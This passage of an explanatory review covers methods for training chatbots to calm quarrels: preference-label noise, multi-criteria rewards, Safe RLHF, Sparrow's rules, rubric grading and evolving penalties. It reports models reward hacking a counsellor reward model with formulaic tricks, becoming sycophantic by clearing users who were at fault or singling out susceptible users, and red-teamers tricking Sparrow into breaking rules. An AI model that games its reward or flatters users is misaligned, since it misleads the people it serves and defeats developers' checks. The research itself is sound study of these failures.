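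These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. PRISM participants rated each reply next to others, so the same plain greeting could reasonably get a score of 10 beside a charming reply and 100 beside a broken one. The 44 cases also come only from pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues had already classed as inconsistent, so they do not show how common inconsistency is.

The same researchers found larger swings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7 percent of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests, because those raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Some of that difference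 may be an artefact, since a person who scores every dangerous request at 100 will look consistent.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one in each pair. For four of each person's choices, the next page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why. Participants did not object to 91 percent of the 200 switches. One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the one they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

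The experiment shows that a rater's written reasons are weak evidence of why they chose a reply. Asking people to explain themselves may therefore not produce the considered judgement that critics of quick choices hope for. The result does not mean that 91 percent of preference labels are wrong, because an ordinary platform records the first click, which these participants made freely. Failing to notice a switch may also reflect poor memory for two unfamiliar texts, and some of the explanations matched the reply that the participant had first chosen.

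Random inconsistency in labels also cannot create a preference for inflammatory replies. Suppose raters prefer a courteous reply to an inflammatory one 75 times in 100, and one label in five then flips at random. The courteous reply still wins 65 times, and the reward gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62. The preference would reverse only if more than half of the labels flipped. In Wu's tests, an 86-million-parameter reward model lost half of its average reward gap when about 16 percent of labels were flipped, and a two-billion-parameter model lost half at about 33 percent. Standard accuracy hardly changed at low rates of flipping, so a developer might not notice the smaller gap.

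Label noise does harm less directly. As Wu flipped more labels, scores depended more on the length of a reply, which suggests that a reward model relies on superficial features when the labels contain little other information. Flipping the labels on the closest comparisons also did far more damage than flipping those on the easy ones. Advice about quarrels probably produces many close comparisons, because sensible people can disagree about whether the woman should ring her sister. A slight but steady bias, such as users' liking for affirmation, could then have more influence than the merits of the advice.

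### Training for how things turn out

If reactions in the moment are unreliable, developers could collect judgements later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, by joking, expressing feelings and talking about themselves, while others avoided one.

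After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the lead was 4 points. Ratings from a single session, which developers usually collect, therefore overstated the lasting appeal of a friendly manner, although they correctly showed that participants found it more engaging. Participants never found these versions more helpful. Across all versions, 23 percent of participants became sadder at the end of conversations while liking the chatbot less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependence. The trial varied how friendly the chatbot was, not how much it provoked or agreed with users.

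Because of this difference, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Developers would still train for ordinary preferences on tasks such as coding and summaries. In the well-being mode, users would choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them as a coach would. Training would reward outcomes such as less regret or progress towards a goal, measured days or weeks later with the user's consent.

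One example is a user who keeps asking whether a love interest who has gone silent still likes them. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, and a rater would probably prefer it to a blunter one. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the situation, but raters who see only one reply at a time would miss that. A developer could instead compare whole conversations by how they turned out, or train a model to predict the outcome from an early part. Comparing outcomes is the most direct method, but it takes the most time and work because somebody has to wait for the outcome and ask about it.

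The main objection is paternalism. Someone has to decide what counts as well-being, and a chatbot that challenges users in the name of their real interests could become preachy or coercive. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, would see a brief reason whenever the chatbot pushed back, and could overrule it or switch it off. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. Critics also point out that follow-up surveys are noisy, get few responses, and could become an excuse for surveillance.

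Making the mode optional answers much of the objection. A person who asks on a calm day to be challenged has also made a choice, arguably a better-informed one than clicking a heart in the middle of a quarrel. But the people most eager to hear that they are right may be the least likely to switch the mode on. Companies already depart from users' raw reactions. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 replies to 360 invented requests, the share of disempowering replies changed little, although users had favoured such conversations in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Few developers simply follow those reactions, so the practical question is how far to depart from them and who decides.

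Regret is also an incomplete measure for quarrels. If the chatbot persuades the woman that her sister alone was at fault, she may feel no regret a year later, like the Claude.ai users who kept their false beliefs. Her sister might regret the advice a great deal, but no survey would reach her because she never used the chatbot. Anderson and colleagues say training should also limit harm to other people. The charge of paternalism is weak here, because paternalism means overriding people for their own good, and the woman's choice of reply doesn't show what her sister wants.

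## Scoring replies on several criteria instead of one

Developers can train on several scores for each reply instead of a single reaction. People, or a model standing in for them, score the reply separately for accuracy, helpfulness, respect and likely effect on the conflict, and the developers combine the scores by an openly stated rule. The set of scores is called a multi-criteria label. Developers can see from these scores why a reply won, and if they dislike the outcome, they can change the rule without collecting new judgements.

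### Adding up the scores

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, in which the developer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a policy drafts three replies to the woman barred from her sister's wedding. One attacks the sister, one calmly suggests a phone call, and one says that families are complicated and only she can decide. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 1, then the totals under three sets of weights, each listed in the order engagement, accuracy, calming.

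| Reply | Engagement | Accuracy | Calming | Total at 1, 0, 0 | Total at 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | Total at 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.90** | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Calm | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.60 | **0.76** | 0.78 |
| Evasive | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.62 | **0.80** |

The provocative reply scores highest on engagement alone, and the calm reply scores highest under the middle set of weights. The evasive reply, which contains almost nothing to object to, beats the calm one whenever the weight on calming exceeds 0.75, so a developer who is worried about provocation and sets that weight to 0.8 gets the evasive reply. If accuracy and calming share the remaining weight equally, the provocative reply beats the calm one once engagement's weight exceeds 0.6. Between those extremes, the calm reply wins under many different weightings, so the developer doesn't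 need to find exact weights, though the scores of real candidates may be much closer together.

Weights are also misleading if the scores have very different spreads. If the calming score ran from 0 to 10 and the others from 0 to 1, the calming score would decide most cases even with a modest weight. Glaese and colleagues therefore rescaled their scores to the same average and spread before adding them.

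One score can offset a known fault in another. Han and colleagues tried filtering their data on hearts to remove its bias against proper refusals, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety score to protect such refusals. The hearts and safety scores tended to conflict, so their relative weights were important.

Multiplying scores makes it harder for a high score to compensate for a low one. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards a model for politically balanced answers, but gives an unhelpful answer no reward, however balanced it is. This is meant to stop the model from giving noncommittal answers. In the wedding example, multiplying the accuracy and calming scores gives 0.06 for the provocative reply, 0.64 for the calm one and 0.45 for the evasive one.

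### Five scores per reply

To collect such labels for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators read a prompt and two replies and scored each reply on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) adds comparisons to these scores. After scoring both replies, annotators chose the better one, rated it "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and explained their choice. They could reject both replies as invalid but could not declare a tie.

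Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements, then dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart and pairs whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This filtering gives a reward model cleaner data, but with advice about quarrels it would discard many of the cases on which sensible people disagree.

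Wang and colleagues then trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on different parts of the data and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

| What the reward model learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five scores | 92.4% |
| The helpfulness score alone | 93.0% |
| Which reply won | 91.5% |
| Which reply won, and by how much | 92.7% |
| The helpfulness score, then which reply won and by how much | 93.7% |

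Predicting five scores was no more accurate than predicting helpfulness alone, and the 0.6-point gap between them on about 3,000 test pairs could be chance. The best model, which reached 94.1 percent after a final adjustment, combined comparisons with helpfulness ratings only. On this evidence, separate scores do not make a reward model better at picking the preferred reply.

Scoring replies on several criteria makes a reward model easier to interpret. A developer can see from a model with five outputs that a reply is correct but wordy. The scores also have a fixed meaning, unlike Bradley–Terry scores, so a developer can discard every reply below a certain level of correctness. RewardBench tests whether a model picks the reply that the benchmark marks as better overall, so it cannot show the benefit of a correction meant to overrule some of people's overall verdicts.

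None of the five scores measures respect or a reply's effect on a conflict. A developer who wanted replies that calm quarrels would have to add those criteria and find out whether annotators could apply them.

### A limit on one score

A developer can set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it, instead of trading one against the other at a fixed rate. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, so the crowdworkers don't have to decide which matters more.

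The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R, and the harmlessness labels train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful replies higher scores. A limit needs a fixed zero, but comparisons reveal only the gaps between scores. Dai and colleagues therefore added a second penalty to the cost model's training,

−log sigmoid(s · C),

where s is +1 for a reply marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. This pushes harmful replies above zero and safe ones below it. The policy then maximises the average of R, subject to the average of C plus a safety margin d being no greater than zero.

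To enforce the limit, they used the Lagrangian method, which turns it into a penalty with an adjustable size, λ. The policy is trained to maximise

average R − λ · (average C + d),

and λ is never negative. Whenever the average breaks the limit, the algorithm raises λ, which makes harm more expensive. When the average is safely within the limit, the algorithm lowers λ again. The two kinds of update alternate until the penalty is just large enough.

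The wedding example shows how this works. Suppose the developer wants as much engagement as possible with an average calming score of at least 0.6. Training maximises

engagement + λ · (calming − 0.6).

At λ = 0, the provocative reply scores highest. Its calming score is only 0.1, so λ rises. The calm reply ties with it when λ reaches about 0.43, and the evasive reply would score highest only if λ exceeded 3. The best policy sends the calm reply five times in seven and the provocative one twice in seven, because this gives an average calming score of exactly 0.6 (5/7 × 0.8 + 2/7 × 0.1).

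An average limit still allows some provocative replies, and training would tend to concentrate them on the users who respond to them most. Dai and colleagues first defined their limit to apply to every reply, but switched to an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version. They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and report that human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful.

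Later methods change how strictly the limit applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average harm in a batch of replies exceeds the threshold. This is simpler, but a few bad replies can still go unpenalised if most of the batch is good.

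A developer using best-of-n sampling can apply the limit to each reply by discarding every candidate below the threshold. If the threshold for calming is 0.5, two replies remain, and the calm one is more engaging. If it is 0.85, only the evasive reply remains, which shows that developers can choose limits badly, just as they can weights.

### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind's Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot for answering factual questions, was an early test of judging rule-following separately from preference. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Raters picked the best of several replies in one task. In another, they tried to trick the chatbot into breaking a particular rule and then judged whether it had. The researchers trained one model to predict preferences and another to estimate the probability that a conversation broke a given rule.

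Sparrow drafted eight replies at a time and sent the one with the highest value of

sigmoid(r − r̄) · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)^(1/n),

where r is the preference score, r̄ is the average preference score, and each q is the probability that the reply keeps one of the n rules. A reply certain to break a rule scores zero however much people like it. But with 23 rules, a reply that has only a 1 percent chance of keeping one and is sure to keep the rest loses just 18 percent of its score. Taking a plain average of the rule scores, as the researchers did during reinforcement learning, would cut the rule part of the reward by only about 4 percent.

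People who tried to make the chatbot Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. Training on preference alone had made it more popular but also more likely to break rules, and adding rule scores reduced violations. This is good evidence that a separate score can correct a problem not captured in preference data.

However, the method did not reduce violations of the rules against insults, stereotypes and microaggressions. Glaese and colleagues suggest that this was partly because, to protect raters from distressing material, they had collected fewer examples for these rules. Insults are the closest of these to an inflammatory reply, so the rules were least effective against a behaviour that is especially important to prevent with angry users.

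Two raters judging the same conversation agreed more when applying rules about specific harms (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than a rule about harm in general (0.37). The general rule was still useful for finding gaps in the specific ones. When raters tried to elicit anything harmful, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered.

### Rubrics graded by a model

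Language models can now do much of this grading, which allows far longer lists of criteria. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to write a rubric of 329 items from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should behave. Each item has a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. It covers one behaviour in one direction, so excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback have separate scores.

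The researchers kept 89 items that were useful for telling replies apart in their experiments. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each graded candidate replies on these items. Each model also read the whole constitution and ranked the same replies from best to worst. The researchers then fitted a reward

r = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β₈₉g₈₉,

where g is a reply's score on an item and β is its weight. They chose the weights that best predicted the rankings, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula in which the judge repeatedly picks a favourite from the replies that remain.

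For Gemma, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution guiding its rankings discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Including a fault in a rubric therefore does not ensure that the reward will penalise it if the weights come from biased judgements. But the mistake was visible as a single weight with the wrong sign, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would have been spread across billions of parameters.

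Gaebler and colleagues tested two corrections. One subtracts an explicit penalty for sycophancy from the fitted reward. The other refits the weights under a sign constraint, so that no undesirable behaviour can have a positive weight and no desirable one a negative weight. The rankings still determine how much each item matters, but not whether it counts for or against a reply. On its own, a sign constraint would usually set a positive weight on sycophancy, like Gemma's, to zero, so the reward would neither encourage sycophancy nor discourage it.

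To measure the effect, they asked the models to rate a text out of five after the user had said they liked or disliked it. The difference between the two ratings shows how far the user's opinion affects the model's rating. For each training text, they drafted one reply for every possible rating and fine-tuned the model on whichever scored highest. Larger penalties substantially narrowed the difference in all three models, even for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and maths solutions. At the strongest settings, the difference was smaller than in the other chatbots they compared, but it did not disappear. The penalty had similar effects when they added it to the sign-constrained reward. Scores on a general knowledge test changed little.

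The original sycophancy criterion looked for praise, which a good poem may deserve. In the final version, it helped to have the grader remove the user's opinion from the conversation, get a new answer from the same model and check whether the verdict changes. It also helped to penalise shifting away from the user's opinion as well as towards it, so the model cannot avoid the penalty by being contrary.

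This check would be harder to apply to a quarrel. A grader can delete the woman's request to be told she is right, but her account of what happened is both the evidence and her side of the story. The experiment also selected from ready-made replies instead of using reinforcement learning, which might train a model to exploit the grader.

### Penalties written during training

A fixed list of criteria covers only the faults that its writers thought of. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues at the health company Sword Health, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that adds criteria as new faults appear. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The danger was reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns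 tricks that raise its score without improving its replies.

Every five training steps, another model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies along with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the replies that scored above average, since training is about to reinforce those. It can add one new penalty at a time, and must have seen the fault in replies to at least two different conversations. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the current list. The reward is

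r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of listed faults in the reply).

The system removes a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

During 200 steps, GLM 5.2 wrote 20 penalties, mostly for padding and formulaic writing, such as asking several questions at once, repeating the user's words at length, offering a menu of options or explaining the science behind a breathing exercise. Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent, and by the end over 90 percent of replies had at least one of the faults covered by the 20 penalties.

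The researchers tested the counsellor on MindEval, in which one model plays a patient and another scores the conversation from 1 to 6.

| Training | Best MindEval score | MindEval score at the end | Reward model's score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

Without penalties, the counsellor got worse on MindEval even as its reward kept rising. With penalties, it finished higher on all five MindEval criteria. The largest gain, from 2.52 to 3.66, was on a criterion that marks down repetitive and formulaic replies, which is close to what the penalties target. GLM 5.2 also served as the judge, but the gains were similar or larger with two other judges. All the patients were simulated, so it is unknown whether real patients would benefit.

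In one example, a user said that irritation at someone's habits "kinda took over" before they could pause. The counsellor trained without penalties replied with a long recap and three techniques to try. The counsellor trained with penalties asked what the user had done, said or felt as the irritation built up. That question seems more likely to lead to a useful conversation about the quarrel.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself by retraining it with about 15,000 extra pairs that contrasted faulty replies with clean ones. Its accuracy hardly changed, and a policy trained on it soon exploited mostly different faults. This suggests correcting the labels once may not be enough.

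None of the 20 penalties deals with hostility or with taking the user's side against someone else. The one closest to addressing affirmation penalises telling users they have made progress before they have said so themselves. Two penalties discourage hedging, including phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark". A counsellor who has heard only one side of a quarrel often has good reason to hedge, so these penalties could remove justified doubt along with padding. Someone with clinical training would need to review the list as it grows.

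### Constructive language and agreement across groups

A developer who wants to score a reply's effect on a conflict could start with classifiers that detect constructive language, such as those Kyrychenko and colleagues applied to PRISM. The classifiers' scores could be used directly in a weighted sum. PRISM's participants did not clearly reward respect, so a separate score for it could add information that their choices did not provide. Kyrychenko and colleagues used the classifiers to study replies, not to train a chatbot, and it is unclear whether any developer has used them for training.

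Like toxicity detectors, these classifiers judge wording, so they would probably give the gentle reply in the wedding example a high score for compassion.

Ranking by agreement across opposed groups, or bridging-based ranking, considers who approves of a text instead of how it sounds. In the version that *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes, a statement's score is its approval rate in the group that likes it least:

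score = min(p₁, p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates in the two groups. Suppose 95 percent of one group and 25 percent of the other approve of a statement, while a milder statement gets 58 and 56 percent. If the groups are the same size, the divisive statement wins on average approval, by 60 to 57 percent, but the milder one wins on bridging, by 56 to 25.

Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, does not need to know in advance who belongs to which group. It estimates each person's rating of a note as

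μ + a(rater) + b(note) + f(rater) · f(note),

where μ is a general average, a is how generous the rater is, and the two values of f are the slants of the rater and the note. If a note is popular only with raters who share its slant, the last term accounts for its popularity. The value b is the approval that remains, so a high b means that people on both sides found the note helpful.

Vague wording might win such approval, as it would for the evasive reply. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this on four sets of votes from Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Vaguer statements were no better at winning support from both groups, and were worse in some of the data. A further analysis found that highly ambiguous statements failed to win over opponents and made existing supporters less enthusiastic. This is encouraging, but the statements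 were about public issues, and people may be more receptive to a vague answer about a private quarrel.

The closest thing to a chatbot trained this way is a system that wrote consensus statements for groups. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) trained a reward model to predict how strongly each person would agree with a statement, given that person's written opinion. The system drafted 16 statements and picked the best one for the group, using a formula that could favour either average agreement or the agreement of the least satisfied members. Predicted agreement was used only to choose among the drafts, while the model that wrote them was fine-tuned using ratings of quality. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes going further by using b as a reward in reinforcement learning, but for writing notes and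 only as a plan for research.

A private quarrel has no existing groups of voters, so a developer could ask some raters to judge a reply as if they were the woman and others as if they were her sister, then use the lower of the two average ratings. A reply that attacked the sister would then score low, even if the raters judging as the woman rated it highly.

### Cost, weights and overlapping criteria

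Scoring every reply on many criteria takes a lot of grading. Gaebler and colleagues needed about 2.35 million grades for Gemma alone, which only an automated grader could supply at reasonable cost. Baldo and colleagues save time by using a small model that checks all the current penalties at once, but it must still run on every reply. More specific labels can partly make up for the extra work by reducing the amount of training data needed. In the Sparrow study, a model trained on individual rules with half the data detected violations better than a general harm detector trained on all of it, scoring 0.81 against 0.77, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

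A more serious objection is that somebody has to set the weights. Gaebler and colleagues moved their models' political answers to the left or right by changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments. The models covered about as wide a range of political positions as the existing chatbots they were compared with, and the shift carried over to political topics left out of training. A company could just as easily change how strongly its chatbot encourages people to reconcile, and its users might never know. Publishing the weights would at least let outsiders see and debate the choice.

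Learning the weights from people's preferences would spare the developer from choosing them, but could bring back the bias that separate scores were meant to remove. Sign constraints are a reasonable compromise when nearly everyone agrees whether a criterion should count for or against a reply, as with sycophancy. They don't help decide how much comfort is worth giving up for better advice. Gaebler and colleagues faced a similar choice with harmful requests, where a higher weight on helpfulness made all three models more helpful and more harmful.

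Criteria can also overlap. Baldo and colleagues use a model to reject any new penalty that repeats an existing one, but five of their 20 penalties still describe some form of unrequested explanation. If all five were active, a reply that explained at length why a breathing exercise works could lose 2.5 points, far more than a reply with a single, worse fault.

Human raters add to the problem when their overall impression of a reply influences their separate scores. Suppose this moves each calming score in the wedding example halfway towards the engagement score. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the calm reply still scores higher than the provocative one, but its lead falls from 0.30 to 0.10. Having different people score each criterion would help, because no one would judge both how enjoyable and how calming a reply was.

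Separate raters would still disagree about what calms a quarrel. Baldo and colleagues cite a finding that even psychiatrists using the same rubric agree poorly when rating chatbots' replies.

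## Whether corrected rewards calm conflicts without flattery or evasion

A developer who scores replies for calming has to decide whether to measure calm between the user and the chatbot or between the user and the other person in the conflict. A chatbot can stay on good terms with the woman barred from her sister's wedding by agreeing with her, but helping her make peace with her sister may mean telling her that she was wrong to reveal the debt. If the grader rewards replies that keep the user content, training could replace provocation with flattery while the calming score rises.

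### Rubrics that turn harmony into agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in human data. They also studied what happens when a language model grades replies for a value that sounds worthy. They started with 3,602 values, and groups of values, that earlier research had found in real conversations with AI. Claude Sonnet 4 estimated how likely each was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. For each of 200 riskier ones, the model then predicted which reply a judge devoted to that value would prefer in 20 pairs, each with one sycophantic and one appropriate reply. The researchers picked 20 distinct values, including empathy, courtesy and social harmony, from those for which the model predicted a preference for the sycophantic reply at least 85 percent of the time.

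Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric for each value, and the researchers paired each rubric with one that prioritised the opposite. They didn't mention sycophancy in their request to Claude Opus, but the social harmony rubric still favours replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The "narrative integrity" rubric penalises replies that question the user's account, so it would mark down an adviser who asked how the sister saw things.

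The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each of the 40 rubrics. Each copy wrote eight replies to each prompt, a larger model scored them from 1 to 5, and training made the replies that beat the group's average more likely. After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested every copy on about 3,300 messages and counted how often it agreed with a claim it should have challenged.

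| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Opposite emphasised (average of 20) | 36.93% |

The gap between the paired rubrics was 2.95 percentage points. About two thirds of it came from emphasising the value and the rest from rewarding its opposite. The gap was 0.34 points at step 10 and 1.66 at step 500, so it was still growing when training stopped. Social harmony had a gap of 3.97 points, and supportiveness had the largest, at 5.98. The individual figures are uncertain because each rubric had only one training run. But the gap was positive for all 20 values, which would happen about once in a million times if each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative.

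Because the researchers selected values they expected to reward agreement, the 2.95 points doesn't estimate a typical rubric's effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising some, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as clinical precision, reduced it. The experiment shows that a rubric can teach a model to agree too readily even if nobody asked for that, and that longer training worsens the problem. It can't show how often this happens in commercial systems.

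It also doesn't show that rewarding harmony has to work this way. The social harmony rubric asks for common ground with the user and does not mention the person the user has fallen out with. A rubric that rewarded repair between them might produce quite different replies, but the researchers didn't try one. They also measured agreement without checking whether the replies calmed anyone.

### Rewarding how users feel

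Some developers reward models directly for how users feel. RLVER, a method for training empathetic chatbots, has a language model play the user and uses its emotion score as the reward. Of the 500 invented users in RLVER's standard set, 24.6 percent privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied that share from zero to 50 percent and trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on each mix. They tested the trained models on 1,000 Reddit posts about conflicts, half of which were written by people whom readers had blamed.

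Before training, the model told 34 percent of the posters who were at fault that they were not in the wrong, and named no fault of theirs. The figure stayed at 34 to 36 percent when training included no validation-seeking users. When training did include them, it rose by about 3 points for every 10 points added to their share. Asking to be told directly if they were wrong hardly helped posters. In the versions trained with 24.6 or 50 percent validation-seekers, the figure rose by an average of 11 points for posters who asked this and 13 points for those who made no request.

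The model might have lost its ability to tell who was at fault, or it might have become more willing to clear everybody. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal-detection theory, a method from the study of perception. Let H be the share of blameless posters whom the model clears and F the share of posters at fault whom it clears. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ],

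where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means that it clears people more readily. The original model cleared 61 percent of blameless posters and 34 percent of those at fault, so d′ was about 0.69 and c about 0.07. According to the paper's estimates, training with 50 percent validation-seekers lowers c by 0.46 and raises d′ by 0.12, which works out at roughly 79 and 50 percent. The model could still tell the groups apart, but it now cleared half of the people who were in the wrong.

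This is encouraging for empathy as a training target, because rewarding good feelings did not increase flattery when no user wanted to be flattered. But many real users do want flattery, and the chatbot usually couldn't identify them. When the researchers told it each user's goal during training, it told validation-seekers they were not at fault at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were, and became stricter with everyone else. Williams and colleagues trained a simulated therapist that singled out susceptible users in a similar way.

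When the reward was instead a rating of the whole conversation by a judge that didn't know the user's goal, the effect on posters who asked for honesty fell from 17 to 13 points. All the users and judges were models, and nearly all the runs used one small chatbot. In a second chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, one version trained without validation-seekers also became 6 points more lenient, so some of the effect there had another cause.

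### Whether warmth costs accuracy

A developer might try to calm users by making the chatbot warmer, without rewarding agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with known answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

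The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, although the increases given in the paper's abstract are 10 to 30 points. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Anger did not significantly change the gap, so the added errors may be a bigger problem with sad users than with angry ones.

As a check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests the warm style caused the errors. But the cold replies were also more direct and concise, so they differed in more than warmth.

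In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran a different check by fine-tuning three models on conversations from the same public collection without changing the tone of the replies. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on misconceptions fell from 74 to 65 percent, the same drop as with warm replies. Across the tests, the unaltered replies often lowered performance as much as the warm ones, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between casual chat logs and exam-style questions.

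Both papers could be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used models with about eight billion parameters and nearly ten times as many conversations, while the cold-style check covered only larger models. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any fine-tuning of this kind. In the original study, only the smallest model's general knowledge declined.

A further experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that the tone still matters. Using 4,803 prompts closer to the test questions, they trained one version of each model to reply warmly to everything and another to suit its tone to the task, such as being firm with mistaken claims and warm with people in distress. The table shows how often each model stayed honest under pressure to say something false.

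| Model | Before training | Warm replies to everything | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The uniformly warm version was the least honest in all three models. With only 125 questions, the smaller differences could be chance, but the pattern suggests that empathy is more to blame than the paper's title implies. Matching the tone to the task is a reasonable remedy, but it did not eliminate sycophancy. On a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B still chose the sycophantic answer about 90 percent of the time, down from 96 percent.

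Shi and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for empathy in a single preliminary run. Its empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its trivia accuracy fell from 35 to 29 percent and its honesty from 26 to 20 percent. One run can't establish a general trade-off. But *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that the patterns of internal activity associated with warmth and sycophancy overlap, and that suppressing sycophancy also made a model less warm. Developers who penalise flattery may therefore have to reward warmth separately to preserve it.

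The danger of training a chatbot for warmth is that it changes the content of its replies as well as their tone. In the *Science* experiments, warm wording alone had no clear effect on people's willingness to make amends.

### Instructions based on nonviolent communication

The June 2026 paper *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* measured calming directly. The researchers gave three small chatbots either ordinary instructions or instructions to acknowledge feelings, avoid blame and ask questions before giving advice. Each chatbot held 500 five-turn conversations with each of three simulated users. A language model judge scored the change in the user's level of conflict from −2 for a sharp escalation to +2 for a marked calming, with 0 for a stalemate.

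The researchers had noticed that larger models were harder to calm when playing the user, so they used three models of increasing size to vary the users' resistance, rather than designing the levels themselves. The least resistant user calmed down in more than 91 percent of conversations, even with ordinary instructions. The table shows the results for the most resistant user, with the figure for ordinary instructions first.

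| Chatbot | Escalated | Stalemate | Calmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% → 56.4% | 11.2% → 17.0% | 24.4% → 26.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.0% → 62.0% | 8.4% → 13.0% | 21.6% → 25.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% → 76.4% | 5.2% → 6.2% | 11.0% → 17.4% |

The instructions made escalation less common, but it was still the usual outcome, and the average conversation with this user still ended worse than it began. For Llama, escalation fell by 8 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 14. Most of the conversations that no longer escalated ended in stalemate for Llama and Qwen, but in calm for Mistral.

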